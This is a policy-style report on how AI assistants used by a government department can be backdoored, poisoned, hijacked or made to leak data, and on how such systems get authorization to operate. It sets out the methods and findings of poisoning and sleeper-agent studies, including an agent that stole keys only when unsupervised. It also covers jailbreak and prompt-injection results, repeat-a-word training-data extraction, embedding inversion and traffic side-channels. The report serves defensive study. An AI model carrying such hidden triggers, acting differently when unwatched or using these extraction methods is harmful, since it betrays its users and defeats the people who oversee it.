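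Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because testers can only observe how the model responds to the inputs they try. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000. There are 200,000⁵ such sequences, or about 3 × 10²⁶, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need about ten billion years to try them all. A tester might guess that an attacker would use the name of an airfield, but would have no reason to guess a meaningless string. An outsider could later put that string on a web page for the assistant to retrieve, combining the backdoor with the planted text described earlier.

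A trigger can also be a situation rather than a phrase. Reese and colleagues describe AdaptiveBackdoor, an experimental agent that stole private keys and altered logs only when it concluded that nobody was supervising it, for example because someone had switched off user confirmation. An acceptance test with engineers watching every action would be unlikely to find that backdoor.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

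Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because they are trained on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, presents evidence against this assumption. The researchers trained 72 models, three for each set-up, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training text.

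Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of 50 was enough to spoil the output noticeably. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack did not work with 100.

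The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the team generally used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. The poisoned share of the text was therefore

share = (250 × 1,680) / (20 × number of parameters).

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor worked about equally well in both, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The poisoned text is about as long as three novels, and one person could easily put that much online. Souly and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, far more than 250 documents.

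The same pattern appeared in other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

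Poisoning 250 web pages may not be enough to corrupt the model on a government network. Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour and easy to spot. Understating one country's repair costs in plausible prose is more complicated, and they do not know whether it would take more documents. A developer's filters might also remove pages of random tokens, though a false but well-written article about an airfield would be much harder to filter out. The models tested were also small by current standards. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

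The most important gap is that the team did not give its pretrained models the safety training that a commercial model receives before release. More training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had inserted it. They say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack from poisoned page to released product.

### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

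The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour, some became better at recognising the exact trigger, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

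Hubinger and colleagues inserted the behaviour deliberately and had full control of the fine-tuning, so their result concerns how hard a backdoor is to remove, not how easily an outsider could insert one. Later in 2024, another team worked from a position closer to an outsider's, in a study that Reese and colleagues summarise. The team poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then put the models through normal safety training. Three of four kinds of attack survived, including one that changed what the model stated as fact. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than a developer would normally use.

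Researchers have shown that a few hundred documents can create a backdoor and that some backdoors survive safety training. No study described here has shown both in the same model at commercial size. An intelligence service with someone on the vendor's staff would not need the backdoor to survive safety training, because that person could add it afterwards.

### What detection can do

TrojAI tested detectors on finished models because a buyer rarely sees the training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prepared collections of clean and backdoored models. Competing research teams submitted software to distinguish the two, and NIST ran it on models the teams had never seen.

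Two approaches did best. Weight analysis checks the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is quick but works less well as models grow, because the traces of a backdoor become too faint among so many weights. Trigger inversion searches for an input that pushes the model towards the same suspicious output in many different contexts, and treats such an input as a possible trigger. This takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge that it was probably the more successful method in the competition.

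NIST scored detectors of backdoored language models by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and guessing scores 0.5. In the April 2024 round, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1.0.

Those backdoors used fixed phrases and worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Some scores fell sharply, and the worst was close to guessing. The sample was small, and detectors for an earlier kind of question-answering model had performed much better after the same change. But an attacker may be content with a backdoor that works only sometimes. If analysts ask about Site B fifty times during a study, a trigger that works one time in five will affect about ten answers.

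The evaluators also tried linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when a backdoor becomes active. Across 40 language models, the average best score was 0.935. It was 0.998 when the harmful text came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. However, the evaluators trained each probe on examples containing the real trigger, so these scores don't show how well probes would work for a department that doesn't know the trigger.

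False alarms are common too. A clean model can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating grass with cows, and a detector may mistake the shortcut for a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans", and attackers can also exploit them. If a detector finds a real backdoor, engineers can retrain the model or cut out parts of it, but they cannot be certain of removing the whole backdoor. For a government buyer, replacing the model would usually be safer than repairing it.

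TrojAI did not test agents, advanced reasoning models or language models much larger than 7 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" because traditional detection takes too much computing power and triggers can now be abstract ideas. They also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack. This is mildly reassuring, since the detectors would probably have caught crude backdoors, but they could have missed subtle ones.

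All of these detectors need the weights, so a department could not itself run them on ChatGPT or Gemini. Chain-of-Scrutiny is one of the few methods that need only ordinary access. It asks the model to set out its reasoning and then checks whether the steps support the answer, because a backdoored model often goes straight from trigger to output. It might well miss a backdoor that also produced convincing reasoning, for example about runway repairs.

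### Malicious files, signatures and provenance

A model file can also do harm with no backdoor in the weights. Some common file formats, including Python's pickle, can contain hidden code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. That code could steal passwords before anyone uses the model. Attackers already distribute files like this, according to Reese and colleagues. People have also uploaded altered models under names that differ slightly from a trusted publisher's, although the best-known example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration.

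Engineers can protect fairly well against a program hidden in a model file. They can insist on a format such as safetensors, which stores the weights without executable code, and open unfamiliar files on an isolated machine. But neither measure will find a backdoor, because a backdoor is part of the weights.

Digital signatures address the separate problem of tampering after the publisher releases the file. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if someone alters even one number, and signs it with a secret key. The recipient recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The hash also lets the department confirm that it is running the same weights its testers examined. When the vendor runs the model in its own cloud, the department never handles the file and has to take the vendor's word that the weights are the same.

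A model can carry a valid signature even if it was corrupted before the publisher signed it. The malicious SolarWinds updates of 2020 carried the company's genuine signature because the attackers had added their code before the company signed them. A model trained on poisoned data would also pass a signature check.

A provenance record covers more of the model's history by listing the datasets, starting model and software used in each stage of training. Ideally, whoever ran a stage signs its entry. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, a department with good records can find out within hours which of its models used it. Without them, it has to ask every supplier, and some may not know. The record still depends on honest entries, and no developer can check every page in a collection of billions. Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks alongside filtering and continuous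 monitoring, and do not expect any one safeguard to be enough.

### Chinese open models

Chinese open models, which are capable and often cheap, attract the most suspicion of sabotage. The main public evidence about them comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the center's September 2025 comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. In one test, agents working in a simulated environment encountered malicious instructions. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents using the US frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly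 malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, drew a broad conclusion from the results, saying they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A Republican congressman, Darin LaHood, hoped they would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

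Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objected that the evaluation contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data, and accused the government of sabotaging open research. The point about evidence is a good one, because a model that obeys a stranger's instructions is badly defended, but this does not show that its developer intended the weakness. Hartford's wider claim that the security criticism is a pretext goes too far. A department would have good reason to keep R1-0528 away from its email even if DeepSeek's mistakes were all innocent.

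Later evaluations make it harder to treat weak security as a feature of Chinese models in general. In July 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. Its testers ran the downloaded weights on CAISI's own servers. They built a simulated office and hid attacks in its invented emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model, they picked whichever of 31 publicly known attacks worked best on one set of cases, then measured it on another. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also withstood attacks that software had tailored to it for longer than the other open models did, though not for as long as the US closed models.

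CAISI tested the US models with their vendors' external safeguards switched on and GLM-5.2 without any, so the safeguards may explain part of the difference between them. But resisting 31 known attacks is not a demanding standard, and the next version, GLM-5.3, did badly against the swarm of attacking agents that Kurakin and colleagues used.

None of the benchmarks listed in the GLM-5.2 assessment tests for backdoors. Other CAISI work on Chinese models has focused on different subjects. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers ability and cost, and puts the model about eight months behind the US frontier but cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven tests. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers how useful that model would be in a cyberattack. However, the administration has renamed the centre, and its official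 job now includes looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. The difference could be deliberate, or it could reflect the Chinese text the model learned from. Either way, this censorship is not a hidden trigger, because anyone can find it by asking the same question in two languages.

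Evidence of sabotage would have to be more specific. The clearest would be a trigger that independent testers could reproduce from the published weights, together with some sign that the developer had put it there. The same standard should apply to a US vendor, which could alter its own model just as easily. Just Security, a law and policy site, raises a possibility that would be particularly hard to rule out: a model that writes sound code for most customers but inserts subtle flaws for a few chosen organisations. Public benchmarks would miss this unless they happened to imitate one of those organisations.

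A government can reasonably refuse a Chinese model for sensitive work without proof of sabotage, because sabotage is hard to detect and the possible harm is large. A complete ban also has drawbacks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argued that cutting off US companies and universities from these models would stop them from testing the models or using them for defence, and that the loss might become clear only during an incident. A department could keep Chinese models out of the basing study but still examine them on an isolated machine, since its contractors may already have built on the same weights.

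## How does sensitive data leak out?

Sensitive data can leak even from an assistant that nobody has corrupted or hijacked. An attacker could steal the basing files through prompt injection, but an analyst could also paste them into the wrong chatbot, or the vendor could keep a copy that someone later steals. The assistant's summaries and the team's own questions can also reveal the plan, even if no file is stolen.

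### Staff who use public chatbots

In the summer of 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. Gottumukkala was then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US civilian government networks. Politico first reported the uploads in January 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), none of the documents was classified, but they were marked "for official use only". CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), blocked ChatGPT for most staff at the time, and Gottumukkala had asked for an exception soon after arriving. Officials said security sensors raised several alerts in the first week of August. Senior officials then reviewed the possible damage, but their conclusions are not public.

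CISA disputes part of this account. Its spokeswoman said Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and last did so in mid-July, which conflicts with the alerts in August. In February, Grassley (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked CISA for copies of the documents and asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove them.

DHS already had an approved chatbot, DHSChat, which keeps users' text inside federal networks. The block on ChatGPT seems to have worked for people without an exception, but the officials senior enough to get exceptions often handle the most sensitive documents.

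Two Australian states have published fuller accounts of similar cases. The NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* describes how a temporary employee uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT in March 2025. The spreadsheet contained personal details of 2,031 people, including some health information. Investigators found no sign that a third party had obtained the data. The authority has since limited manual downloads from its main systems and blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools.

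A case in neighbouring Victoria harmed integrity as well as confidentiality. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the state's privacy regulator, OVIC, concerns a worker who used ChatGPT to draft a court report about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. According to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*, the regulator found that the court report contained inaccurate personal information and played down the risks to the child, and it told the department to ban and block a range of such tools.

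Known cases are probably a small fraction of the total. If a basing analyst photographs a page with a personal phone and uploads the picture at home, the department's sensors have nothing to detect. A ban can encourage this if staff have no approved tool that works as well.

### Copies and logs at the vendor

Vendors usually keep prompts after the conversation ends. They may store them in the user's chat history, in logs that staff use to investigate faults or abuse, and in backups. Vendors of public chatbots may also use prompts to train later models. Business and government customers can usually negotiate shorter retention, and some vendors offer "zero data retention", under which they do not store prompts once the model has answered.

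A court can override a vendor's deletion policy. In May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order covered consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention agreements, and OpenAI had to keep saving newly deleted conversations until late September. Gottumukkala's uploads fell within that period. If they went through a consumer account, deleting the conversation would not have removed it from OpenAI's systems.

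Thieves also target stored conversations. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. A vendor's suppliers can leak data too. In November 2025 an attacker copied records about OpenAI's business customers from Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to measure traffic on its website. The records included names and email addresses but no prompts. Such a list would still help an intelligence service choose targets for convincing fake emails.

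The most serious government example involves email, not AI. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins to cloud mailboxes and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. A federal review board blamed security lapses at Microsoft. The hackers did not need anyone's password, so no password policy at the State Department could have stopped them.

Establishing which company failed often takes time. In October 2026 a group published records identifying more than 41,000 DHS employees and contractors, and said the data came through a login service supplied by Okta. MeriTalk's *DHS Breach and GSA Audit Highlight Risks to Personnel and Operations* notes that nobody has confirmed this route, and that Okta has no evidence of a breach of its systems.

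### Vendor staff and Microsoft's "digital escorts"

Maintaining the computers that run a model can give people a way to reach the data. In July 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud for nearly a decade. The department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft worked around this rule by using "digital escorts", US workers with security clearances who typed in the foreign engineers' commands. The arrangement covered data up to Impact Level 5, the level at which GenAI.mil now operates.

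An engineer in China opened a support ticket, met an escort on Microsoft Teams, and sent commands that the escort pasted into the government system. One staffing company advertised the escort job at $18 an hour and required a security clearance but not technical skill. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, told ProPublica that escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious.

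Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data, and that it trained the escorts and had a separate process for reviewing requests. A former vice-president, Pradeep Nair, said controls such as audit logs made the remaining risk minimal. ProPublica did not find that any of the engineers had stolen data. But escorts cannot judge whether a command is safe if they do not understand it, and audit logs help only if they are read by someone who understands them.

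The department had approved the arrangement, apparently without senior officials understanding it. Microsoft's 125-page security plan of February 2025 mentioned escorts for "non-screened personnel", but ProPublica found no mention of China or foreign engineers in it.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on the Defense Department's cloud in July 2025, and the department opened an investigation. In September the department changed its security requirements for cloud companies, according to ProPublica. Only people from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on its cloud systems, and escorts must be technically qualified in the system concerned. Logs must identify the escort and the person escorted, give their countries of origin, and record the commands and changes they made.

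Congress added a ban in the defence policy law of December 2025. ProPublica says it applies to anyone based in China or another adversarial country, but GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* says it applies to citizens of those countries. A Chinese citizen working for Microsoft in Dublin would be banned only under GovWin's description. Both the law and the September rules concern the Defense Department, but Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in GCC, another of its government clouds.

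AI vendors' employees could also leak data from classified networks. OpenAI has cleared engineers working alongside government staff there. Security clearances reduce the risk that an employee is untrustworthy but do not eliminate it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that on 27 October 2026 Emil Michael ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on those networks, including how vendors should get access to customer data.

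### Recovering text that a model has memorised

Training can store exact passages in a model's weights, because the best way to predict a distinctive passage may be to repeat it word for word. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated a large amount of text with the model, then picked out passages that were unusually easy for it to predict. Of the 1,800 passages they checked, 604 were copies of training text, and some contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses.

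Safety training discourages commercial chatbots from reproducing their training text, which should make them harder to exploit, but researchers have bypassed it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced training text instead. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages for about $200. They told OpenAI before they published, and OpenAI later restricted this kind of prompt.

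An attacker needs only permission to send questions to the model, but cannot easily choose what comes out. Nasr and colleagues confirmed that the passages they extracted were real by matching them against a huge collection of web text. A foreign service could not do that with a secret memo, so it might not know whether a price in the output was real or invented. It would do better if it knew how the memo began, because it could ask the model to continue from there. Official documents often have standard openings, which makes this easier. Carlini and colleagues found in later work that larger models memorise more and that repeated passages are the most likely to come out, which matters for a department whose files might contain thirty drafts of the same paragraph.

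None of this endangers the basing files if the assistant only retrieves them, because retrieval does not change the model's weights. Training a model on them would create the risk, so contracts commonly forbid vendors to train on government data. However, the Pentagon reportedly plans to have companies train military versions of their models on classified material. The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that this would happen in accredited data centres, that the department would keep ownership of the data, and that cleared company staff would see it only in rare cases. These arrangements protect the data from the company but not from the model's users. File permissions do not carry over into the weights, so an analyst cleared for the logistics reports might be able to extract a passage from an intelligence report that only a few people may read.

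### Reconstructing text from a document store

The retrieval software keeps an embedding of each passage, a list of numbers that it compares during a search. These numbers look meaningless, but John Morris and colleagues showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) that they can be used to reconstruct the original text. A department should therefore protect embeddings as carefully as the files.

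Let *φ* be the software that turns text into an embedding, and *e* the embedding that an attacker has stolen. The attacker looks for the text *x* whose own embedding is most similar to *e*:

*x̂* = argmax over *x* of cos(*φ*(*x*), *e*)

Here cos is a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Trying every possible text would take too long, so the researchers trained a model to make a first guess. They computed the guess's embedding, compared it with *e*, and had the model correct the text. After repeating this up to 50 times, they recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. In a test on clinical notes, they recovered 89% of the patients' full names.

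The attacker needs a copy of the embeddings and the ability to run the same embedding software, which is often a public product. Attackers may no longer always need the same software. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from an unknown system into those of a known one, then inferred some of the documents' contents.

A sentence stating the top price for Site B would fit into 32 tokens, but retrieval systems usually store longer passages, and Morris and colleagues recovered far fewer of those exactly. An attacker would probably learn that a passage concerned the price of Site B, but might not get the right figure. Morris and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise to the embeddings made reconstruction much worse and hardly affected search, but they did not test an attacker who had trained on noisy embeddings.

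### Files that too many people can open

Most office assistants apply the user's own permissions, so they retrieve only files that the user could already open. This is sensible when the permissions are right, but they can be too broad. In October 2025 auditors at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and much federal purchasing, did only limited testing and found sensitive material in discussion groups that anyone with a GSA email account could read. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Sensitive Information Exposed in GSA’s Google Groups* (2025) lists a memorandum to the Army with estimated costs, Air Force correspondence on the price and configuration of equipment, and an audit of a defence contractor. The auditors had warned GSA about a similar problem in its Google Drive six months earlier.

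A fuller audit of the Drive, published in October 2026, found 116 sensitive documents open to every GSA user. They included building security information and vendors' proposals (Will, 2026, *GSA exposed sensitive information to all agency users on Google Drive*). GSA had a data loss prevention tool to scan files for sensitive content, but MeriTalk reports that it could not scan beyond 15 megabytes and that officials had not fully reviewed its search terms. GSA found no sign that anything had reached outsiders.

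An AI assistant would make the same mistake more harmful, although the auditors did not blame one for any of this. A badly shared file used to have some protection because few people knew it existed. Suppose someone saved the basing team's note on price in a folder open to the whole department. An employee in another office could ask the assistant "what are we paying for overseas leases?" and get the figure in seconds, without ever having heard of the folder.

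Labels can help software withhold such files, but only if staff apply them correctly. In November 2026, *Government's landlord scrutinized for its handling of sensitive contracting information* (Will, 2026) reported another inspector general's finding that staff in GSA's buildings service "lack a clear understanding" of the rules for sensitive information.

### When harmless files add up to a secret

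Even with perfect permissions, an AI system could still give an answer more sensitive than any of its sources, which is the problem Garrett Lee described. Security officials call this aggregation. The fitness company Strava provided a well-known example when it published a map of its users' exercise routes. In January 2018 an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, noticed that soldiers' runs, which revealed almost nothing individually, together traced the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan.

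US classification rules have long recognised this. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they revealed a connection that met the usual test for secrecy and did not appear in any item alone. The basing team's store might include these four unclassified files:

| File | What it suggests alone |
|---|---|
| A contract to test the water supply at Site B | Routine survey work |
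| A request for 30 places on a course in Site B's local language | Staff training |
| A cancelled hotel booking near Site C | A change of travel plans |
| An order for portable fuel tanks, due in March | An ordinary purchase |

An analyst asks for "a short update on the basing study". The assistant answers that the department appears to have dropped Site C and to be preparing Site B for aircraft by the spring. The analyst had permission to read all four files, and the assistant broke no access rule. But the answer may be secret, and it is now stored in the chat history of an unclassified system. This may go unnoticed because none of the files carries a classification marking for the software to copy.

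Checking every combination of files in advance is impractical because a store of 40,000 documents contains about 800 million pairs and more than 10 trillion groups of three. Checking each answer makes more sense, but someone has to decide what makes an answer secret.

The Pentagon is now trying to automate part of that judgement. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that, if the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions. Such decisions are the first rulings that a piece of information needs protection, and only specially designated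 officials have been able to make them. The wording leaves unclear whether the software would make the decisions or mainly record and apply them. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models ACME would use.

The first small deployment is due within 180 days, or by early April 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Feinberg argued that outdated procedures produce wrong classifications and trap useful data in separate systems. An Air Force notice in August had described hundreds of officials using old programs and making many errors, and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

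Some earlier evidence suggests that software can handle the context. In 2024 a Pentagon records official, J.D. Smith, said a University of Maryland project had shown that models could distinguish a "kiloton of grain" in an agriculture document from a kiloton in a nuclear one. Federal News Network's *DoD study sees 'big breakthrough' with using AI for declassification* (2024) gives no error rate for the project. Reading one document in context is also easier than recognising what it adds to thousands of others.

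Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that officials are right to worry about overclassification and that automation could reduce human mistakes. But he warned that software could misclassify material faster, and that quicker declassification could help an adversary piece together secrets from separate releases. On a backlog of 140 million pages, an error rate of 1% would mean 1.4 million wrong decisions. ACME's records would also need strong protection, because a complete list of what the department considers secret would show a foreign intelligence service where to look.

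### What the questions reveal

An outsider who sees only the team's questions, not the files or the answers, may still learn sensitive information. Suppose the basing team asks about runway strength at all three sites on Monday. On Wednesday it asks how to withdraw from talks with Site C's government, and on Friday it asks how many school places there are near Site B. The questions contain no secret documents, but an outsider can work out the shortlist and the likely choice from them. The outsider can also learn from which sites the team stops asking about.

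In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches for research, with users' names replaced by numbers. New York Times reporters still identified user 4417749 from her searches as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia. Removing the analysts' names from a vendor's logs would likewise do little to hide a basing study.

The vendor can read the questions if it keeps or monitors them. If the assistant searches the web, the search company receives the search terms, and the owner of each page it opens can see the request. The owner of a little-read page about the Site B airfield might well notice several visits in a week from a US government address.

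Someone who sees only the encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot can sometimes work out the subject of the conversation. Most chatbots send an answer a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each packet. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), the Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or trained software to recognise conversations about one chosen topic from these patterns. It worked well on most of the 28 models they tested. In a simulation with 10,000 other conversations for every target one, the software could identify between 5% and 20% of the target conversations for many of the models, with no false alarms. The attacker must be able to watch the network, as an internet provider or a host government could if an analyst worked from a hotel near Site B. OpenAI, Microsoft and others have since added random padding to their answers, which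 makes the patterns harder to read.

### Safeguards and the risk that remains

| Leak | Main safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use a public chatbot | An approved tool that is good enough to use, and blocks on the others | Personal phones and exceptions for senior staff |
| The vendor keeps prompts | Zero retention, or hosting under government control | Court orders, faults, and the customer's own chat history |
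| Vendor staff reach the data | Encryption with keys the department holds, and qualified supervision | The model has to process readable text, so some administrators may still reach it |
| The model memorises text | No training on sensitive files, or a separate model for each group of cleared users | Users within a group can still extract one another's files |
| An attacker inverts embeddings | The same protection for embeddings as for the files | Anyone who breaks into the store gets both |
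| Permissions are too broad | A permissions audit before the assistant goes live | New files that staff share wrongly afterwards |
| Harmless files add up | Smaller document stores, and a check on each answer | Facts that a user combines across several answers |
| Questions reveal the plan | Local copies of web pages, and the same questions about every site | Timing, volume, and whatever the vendor logs |

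Some of these safeguards conflict. The State Department discovered the 2023 email theft because it had paid Microsoft for more detailed logs than most customers received, and had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. A department that keeps no record of prompts has little chance of catching an employee who uses the assistant to collect files. But a full record of the basing team's prompts also reveals what the team is thinking, so it needs at least as much protection as the price note, and very few people should be able to read it.

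## How does a system get permission to handle government data?

A US government system may handle official data only after a named official accepts the risk of running it, a decision called an authorization to operate (ATO). Its legal basis is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which Congress passed in 2014 to update a 2002 law. FISMA makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information and requires the agency to have a security programme that follows NIST's standards. Congress and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversee the agencies' work.

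Agencies comply with FISMA by following NIST's Risk Management Framework (RMF). *Outpaced*, Carroll's (2026) study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that approval under the framework covers the people, procedures and technology that together do a particular job, never the technology alone.

The authorizing official, often a general or a senior civilian, accepts the risk. The DoD instruction on the framework (DoD, 2022) requires this person to work for the government and have relevant expertise in the technology. Contractors can test the system but cannot accept the risk. One official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff, and Carroll found that many officials lack deep knowledge of the systems they approve.

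### The basing assistant, step by step

Suppose the basing team builds its assistant as a separate system on a government cloud that officials have already approved. The Risk Management Framework (RMF) has seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor.

To prepare, the team assigns responsibilities, decides what counts as part of the system and finds an authorizing official. The system includes the document store and the web search tool as well as the model. Finding the right official can take months because the department has no complete directory. The Department of the Air Force has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, each covering a field such as aircraft, finance or civil engineering. A study of overseas airfields could fall under several of these fields.

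The team then categorises the system by rating the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. Suppose it rates confidentiality as moderate, integrity as high, because a false figure could send the department to the wrong country, and availability as low. A civilian agency would take the highest of the three:

overall level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability) = high

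The Defense Department uses a different instruction, CNSSI 1253, which keeps the three ratings separate. The basing team could therefore apply strict integrity controls without paying for a system that never goes offline.

Next, the team selects its security controls. NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, contains more than 1,000, and most military and intelligence systems need several hundred. NIST expects agencies to adapt the list to the mission. Carroll found that officials often care most about a smaller set they rarely write down, so the team may have to guess what its official will insist on. Most of the catalogue predates the wide use of language models, so the team may need extra controls for the model itself.

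The controls are easier to implement on an approved cloud because the assistant inherits many of them. This means the cloud company or a shared government service operates those controls, and the team reuses the evidence that they work. The codes in the table come from NIST's catalogue.

| Control | What the assistant inherits | What the team still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access (PE-3) | Guards and locks at the data centre | Protect its own offices |
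| Login (IA-2) | The department's shared login service | Close accounts when people leave |
| Network boundary (SC-7) | Firewalls around the cloud | Decide whether the assistant may reach the open web |
| Software repairs (SI-2) | Repairs to the cloud's own machines | Repair the search software and connectors it added |
| Reviewing logs (AU-6) | A record of events | Read the record and recognise misuse |
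| Least privilege (AC-6) | Software that enforces permissions | Decide who may read the price note |

According to Carroll, an application designed to run on an approved platform inherits more than 80% of its required controls. This percentage counts controls and does not measure risk. The team's own decisions about permissions and web access would do the most to stop the attacks described earlier. EchoLeak, for instance, sent data out through an approved Microsoft service, so a well-run firewall would have let the data through.

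An assessor then checks whether the controls work. Assessments range from inspections of the system to reviews of the paperwork alone, and some officials have given approval over the phone. Some assessors have asked programmes that run entirely in a cloud for diagrams of physical hardware. A good assessor of the basing assistant would log in as a user who is not allowed to read the Site C file and try to get its contents from the assistant, while one who knew only the paperwork might just confirm that the team had an access policy.

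The authorizing official reads the results and the list of remaining weaknesses, then approves the system, approves it with conditions or rejects it. A sensible condition would be to keep web search off until the team has separated it from the internal files. An ATO can last up to three years, but an official may limit it to one year if the programme is funded only for that long.

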